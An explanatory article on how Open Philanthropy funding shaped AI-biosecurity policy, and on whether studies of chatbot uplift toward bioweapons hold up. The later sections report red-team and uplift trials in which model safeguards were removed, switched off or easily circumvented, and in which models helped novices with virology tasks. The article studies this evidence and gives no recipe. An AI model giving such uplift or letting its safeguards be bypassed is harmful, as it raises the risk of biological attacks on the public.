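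CHS staff may well have discussed AI with officials privately before November. The center founded a Capitol Hill steering committee on pandemic preparedness with members of both chambers in 2020, so it already had contacts in Congress. But Bordelon, who was looking for such connections, credited RAND, not CHS, with a role in the order. He described no contact between officials and SecureBio.

Others had raised the alarm by the summer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate panel on 25 July that his company had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had been working with AI developers since February, according to *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). Casagrande also briefed White House officials. Bloomberg Law's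 *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him arriving with a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could, if assembled correctly, start a pandemic. A chatbot had given him the recipe. A demonstration like that could easily have impressed officials more than a think tank's memo.

Anthropic has ties to Moskovitz and Karnofsky, so its warning was not clearly independent of Open Philanthropy. But Anthropic was not a grantee, and it had its own models and its own reasons to issue the warning.

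CHS may have influenced the debate indirectly through its vocabulary. In July 2023, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, submitted a comment to the White House science office titled *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters*. It opens with the center's definition of global catastrophic biological risks, which dates from the first year of the center's large Open Philanthropy grant. The money may therefore have affected AI policy partly through other people's use of the center's older work, which is much harder to trace than a fellow's salary.

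### The meeting of 29 November 2023

A month after the order, CHS brought 51 people together at a Washington hotel to discuss what the law should require next. Its report, *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023), lists staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. Ten participants, including Buchanan, came from White House offices, and others came from five federal departments. British officials joined remotely. RAND sent four people, including Alstott. Nobody attended under SecureBio's name, though one participant came from MIT, where Esvelt works.

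The report gives the center's views, not a consensus. CHS wanted the government to forbid the release of highly capable models until developers had tested them for "substantial pandemic risks" and reduced any they found. Independent evaluators with biological expertise would take part, and the government would make spot checks. CHS also asked Congress for a liability law that would make developers pay for harm if they fell below a legal standard of care and give some protection to those who behaved responsibly. One option was strict liability for catastrophes, under which a company could be liable even if it had not been careless. CHS also suggested that the federal law could override conflicting state laws, which the companies might have welcomed.

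These were strong measures for a danger that CHS called "nascent." CHS wrote in a footnote that it was still unclear how much AI models would lower the barriers to making bioweapons. It argued that models were improving quickly and that rules should be in place before the models became dangerous. Skeptics can reasonably reject that argument, but CHS was open about the uncertainty.

When Bordelon asked about its AI work, CHS said it had held only one recent meeting on the subject, that Open Philanthropy had not funded the meeting, and that it "did not touch on existential risks." CHS's claim about funding is plausible, and the meeting report names no sponsor. But Open Philanthropy's broad support may still have paid the salaries of the people who organized the event.

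Whether the claim about existential risk is accurate depends on the definition. The report never mentions human extinction. It gives the meeting's focus as global catastrophic biological risks and says governments should start with pandemics that are "potentially unstoppable and could result in global loss of life." This falls short of extinction, so the reply is accurate in the narrow sense. But an unstoppable pandemic has no obvious upper limit on deaths, so the report would surprise someone who had read only the reply. Describing the work as "one meeting" also made it sound smaller than it was. Eleven days before the article appeared, CHS had published plans to propose a regulatory framework and a liability law in 2024.

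### What became of the proposals

After the meeting, CHS sent federal bodies at least ten sets of comments between February 2024 and October 2025. Most responded to public requests for comment, which anyone may answer, so the filings show persistence more than privileged access. In April 2024, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues wrote to the biotechnology commission on behalf of CHS and three other organizations, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative (*Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*).

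That August, CHS staff called for national rules on models trained on biological data, a subject the November meeting had mostly set aside. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), the biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the government should understand what the models can do before regulating them.

Biden's officials used language similar to CHS's. In May 2024, Sherwood-Randall said the country should build safety "into the fabric of AI-driven biotechnology development" (*Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security*). But she also cited Biden's biotechnology order of September 2022, which he signed before ChatGPT's release and more than a year before CHS first published work on AI policy.

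President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was signed, and three days later issued a new order that in effect ended its safety-testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 still kept some of the biosecurity agenda. It called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders and customers, and for government evaluations of frontier models for biological and other security risks. CHS had sent comments on the plan in March, and in August it published a guide to the plan's biosecurity measures. Its advice may have helped, but DNA screening already had wide support. More than 30 leading gene-synthesis companies had committed to it voluntarily, and Alstott had recommended it in 2023.

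Jassi Pannu of CHS described what remained undone to a House subcommittee in December 2025. In Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, she asked Congress to do five things:

- let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation define which biological models pose risks to society;
- pay for it to track language models, AI agents and laboratory robots;
- have the White House science office set controls on the most dangerous biological data;
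- make sure new laboratory safety rules cover organisms and toxins designed with AI;
- pass a law on gene synthesis.

She noted that companies could report safety tests to the government but did not have to. In May, Trump had ordered replacement rules for DNA screening within 90 days, but these were also overdue. Two years after the November meeting, neither its main demand, mandatory testing before release, nor the liability framework had become law. CHS could point to government tests of some frontier models, but those tests required the companies' agreement.

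The change of president and opposition from industry both explain much of this failure. In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched a consortium to promote open-source AI, and Bordelon reported that both companies were beginning to resist efforts to slow the technology. CHS was asking the new administration for rules that some of the world's richest companies did not want, and the administration had come to office promising to remove barriers to AI. Any influence that Open Philanthropy's money bought in Washington was not enough to secure those rules.

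The White House became interested in AI risks again in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with CHS. Platformer attributed the renewed interest to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into software that officials saw it as a national security risk. The administration briefly considered licensing, but its order of 2 June was a light-touch measure on cybersecurity, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the*. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) likewise found that the order relied on companies' voluntary cooperation.

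*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post report published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes recent briefings on biological risks between OpenAI, the White House and half a dozen agencies. OpenAI had already briefed the administration after finding in 2025 that its models were close to its own "high" level of biological capability. AI companies now had direct access to officials and could show them results from their own models. The DNA screening rules had still not appeared, more than a year after Trump's deadline.

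By then the Trump administration had lost much of its ability to judge such warnings itself. Biden's White House had built a biosecurity team of up to 30 people. Under Trump the team shrank until, at times, nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to three former officials. The administration disputed that its commitment had weakened and called the Biden-era screening policy inadequate. The small group that replaced the team included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. In 2023, Zwetsloot had defended Horizon by saying that government offices should have their own permanent experts and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

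## Whether the warnings have support independent of the funder

A donor's money can change which questions researchers ask, how they design a test, which results they publish and how strongly they word them, but it cannot change how much an AI model would help someone make a virus. Knowing who paid for a finding is therefore a good reason to check it, but not to believe the opposite.

Suppose that researchers who depend on a worried donor would report a danger 90% of the time if it existed and 80% of the time if it did not. Their report would be only weak evidence of the danger, because they would probably have made it either way, but it would not be evidence against the danger. A reader who discovers the bias should therefore return to roughly their earlier estimate, and still needs a test that could have come out differently.

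### What anyone could Google

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known objection to the research itself. She told Politico that a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding had shown only what a person could "literally Google." Two 2023 papers by people at SecureBio and MIT fit her description of the study. Her objection applies to both, because neither had a control group limited to a search engine.

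The first, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), describes an exercise in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science had an hour to ask chatbots, including GPT-4, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave general advice about obtaining them. Soice and colleagues called this "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments," and admitted that chatbots could not yet guide an amateur through reliably causing a pandemic. Yet they also predicted that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies such agents, a prediction that an hour-long classroom exercise cannot support.

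The paper's recommendations raise a conflict of interest that has little to do with Open Philanthropy. Soice and colleagues wanted outside specialists to evaluate new models before release, which SecureBio now does, sometimes for a fee. They also wanted companies to screen all synthetic DNA, and Esvelt was affiliated with a foundation that works on such screening.

The second paper, led by Anjali Gopal and released in October 2023, examined models that anyone can download. Participants with some training in biology asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with its safeguards removed, how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had compiled their own complete list from the internet and published science, so the information was available without the model. The study had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so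 nobody could tell how much the model had helped.

One team member later agreed that a search control would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one and decided against it. The same team member also accepted that the paper did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism by amateurs significantly more likely, but stood by the warning about future models, which might serve as cheap expert tutors. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judged such studies by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do. They concluded that the studies "on their own, do not show an increased marginal societal risk," though they did not call the analysis flawed.

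The fullest attack on this literature is *Propaganda or Science*, which a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, posted in November 2023 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had argued that some powerful models might be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn looked for evidence both that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. The second condition matters because, if nearly all of the difficulty is in growing or testing the agent, even perfect instruction from a model would help very little.

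None of the citations passed 1a3orn's check, and several led back to the MIT class. The best evidence came from Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, but the company had published its conclusions without the data. 1a3orn also found that Open Philanthropy had given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, about $1.4 million to SecureBio and $77,000 to the person who wrote another cited paper. 1a3orn considered whether the funder had sincerely wanted to know the answer and paid for studies that could not find it, or had wanted respectable citations for a policy it already favored, and thought the truth might lie between the two.

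Commenters found errors in this account. The policy paper had not proposed banning existing open models, and it disclaimed in a footnote any view that they were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that he or she had paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models. James Smith, a commenter, pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research that found AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. Another noted that 1a3orn's own evidence for the second requirement came from a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. A funder trying to buy one conclusion would not have paid for this work. But the criticism of the evidence still holds, because the control groups are missing regardless of who paid.

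A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, offered another defense by saying that researchers in this field have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. This is plausible, because a realistic recipe would itself be a hazard. 1a3orn replied that people who ask for laws on the basis of secrets must be above reproach in their reasoning and their funding. That seems right, because outsiders who cannot check a finding have to rely on the person reporting it, and then a shared donor matters a great deal.

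### Tests with a comparison group

Open Philanthropy has funded RAND's technology and biosecurity work, yet RAND published a result that the funder's critics could use. In RAND (2024), teams played attackers planning a large biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts scored how viable the plans were, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. 1a3orn had accused Open Philanthropy of paying for studies that would reach the same answer whatever the facts were, but within months RAND, one of its largest grantees in the field, had reached a different one.

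Fifteen plans are too few to detect a modest advantage, however, and the chatbots' safeguards may have blocked some information the models could have provided. Walsh (2024) noted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some teams struggled to get past the safeguards. RAND therefore added a team with long experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. RAND attributed this mainly to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not its use of the model, but that explanation is hard to test with only one such team.

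OpenAI ran and paid for its own comparison in early 2024, with 100 participants, and likewise found no significant increase in access to the information an attacker would need. It had a commercial reason to welcome that result. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by scientists for a group of governments, accepts these early results and says that chatbots from 2023 did not significantly increase the risk. It also warns against comparing each model only with the technology just before it, since many small increases can add up to a large one that goes unnoticed.

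Newer models know far more. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions on solving practical problems in virology laboratories, many of them with photographs. The leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialties. *New Lab Partner* (Chow, 2025) reports that researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university worked on the study with SecureBio. The money came through the AI Safety Fund, according to *Latest from the FMF*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. AI companies thus paid for a test on which their own products looked alarming. But SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety were both Open Philanthropy grantees. The test also measures how well a model answers questions, which may differ from how much it helps a person.

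Researchers call that help "uplift," meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with other resources, such as a search engine. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured it on biology tasks done on a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

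Most of the study's authors worked at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. The study has more serious weaknesses than these affiliations. Only ten people took the multiple-choice and written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and some participants had previously worked on evaluating models. Still, those problems alone can't easily explain an effect this large. Models working by themselves often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

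The laboratory result was much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models whose safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completing the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%) did.

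The comparison is weak because there were so few successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the observed rates, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures favored the AI group. It had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and more of its members completed the step at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the advantage at about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one would fit the data well.

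Both studies used models from about the same time, so their results probably differ because they tested different kinds of work. Good answers don't give someone steady hands or the ability to spot unhealthy cells, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But part of the trouble came from the models, which often gave wrong answers on a task that required analyzing genetic sequences. Better models could fix that without anyone becoming more skilled at lab work.

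The laboratory trial also had ties to groups and people connected to Open Philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for it. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, although funders had no authority over the design. SecureBio staff helped with the study, and Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) commented on the draft. The board also included Kathleen Vogel, a scholar known for stressing how hard it is to turn written knowledge into a biological weapon. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them. Given these precautions and a headline result that was not alarming, bias toward the warnings is a poor explanation for the findings.

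| Study | Who ran it | Money and ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | MIT and SecureBio | Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio | Chatbots gave general advice about four viruses; no control group |
| Second SecureBio paper, 2023 | SecureBio and MIT researchers | Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio | Participants found some of the steps to a virus; no search-only group |
| RAND, 2024 | RAND | RAND had Open Philanthropy gifts | No significant difference in the viability of attack plans |
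| OpenAI's comparison, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | No significant increase in access to information |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio and partners | AI Safety Fund, through the Frontier Model Forum; two partners had Open Philanthropy grants | Leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio | These two employed most of the authors | Novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks |
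| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard Foundation | 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without completed the main laboratory tasks |

By late 2026, even the newest models in these studies were more than a year old and well behind the best ones available. In an essay that *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* summarizes, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a well-powered trial with people costs millions and goes out of date when the next model appears. He ranks evidence in four tiers: reasoning from first principles, model tests, human trials, and an actual attack. He thinks model tests are the best cheap evidence available.

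### Judgments from companies, governments and skeptics

AI companies have acted on the warnings, at some disadvantage to themselves. Anthropic applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, partly because its own trials had found that the model notably helped novices plan how to acquire a bioweapon. This is weak independent confirmation, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and the company was in effect checking its own forecast. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told Congress in July 2023 that models might fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier trials of this kind as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants.

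OpenAI, which found that its models were close to its own "high" level of biological capability, is more independent of the funder, though Karnofsky once sat on its board. Google and the Trump White House have also treated AI biorisk as a serious emerging problem. Open Philanthropy's grants are unlikely to explain the view of an administration that cut back Biden's biosecurity team and revoked his AI order. The British government's AI Security Institute has run its own hands-on laboratory studies, though Hong and colleagues describe earlier studies of this kind as small, short or both.

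A group can have different donors from SecureBio and still invite people who share SecureBio's worries, so not every outside source is an independent check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) came out of a June 2025 roundtable of academic, industry and government experts. The Federation's partner was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

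The skeptics have interests too. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on two possible dangers: chatbots that help with information and planning, and specialized AI tools that help design new biological agents. They found the research immature and often speculative. Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell AI models and would bear the cost of strict rules. One was Nick Frosst, who had dismissed existential risk from language models in VentureBeat. Their objection deserves the same treatment as the warnings. It was a fair criticism of the 2023 papers, but the larger studies of 2026 address part of it, at least for chatbots.

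Many of the remaining doubts concern tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. If making a pathogen depends on it, a user who lacks it will fail even if a chatbot explains every step. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025), argues that experts overrate this barrier. Its main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One man's success with chemicals is weak evidence about growing viruses. The laboratory trial gives some support to the paper's argument, because more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. But the low completion rate for the whole sequence supports the skeptics' view that the barrier is real.

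CHS, the center that Bordelon named, is now most worried about specialized models trained on data that link the genetics of viruses to traits such as how easily they spread. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu says the concern is these models rather than ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude. None of the studies in the table tested the danger from specialized models, so they neither support nor undermine this newer warning.

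The two kinds of model may not stay separate for long. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to ask biological questions of AI agents, which will run the specialized tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of those tools are open source and lack safeguards, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. If Moulange is right, a trial that gives novices only a chatbot would miss much of the help available to them.
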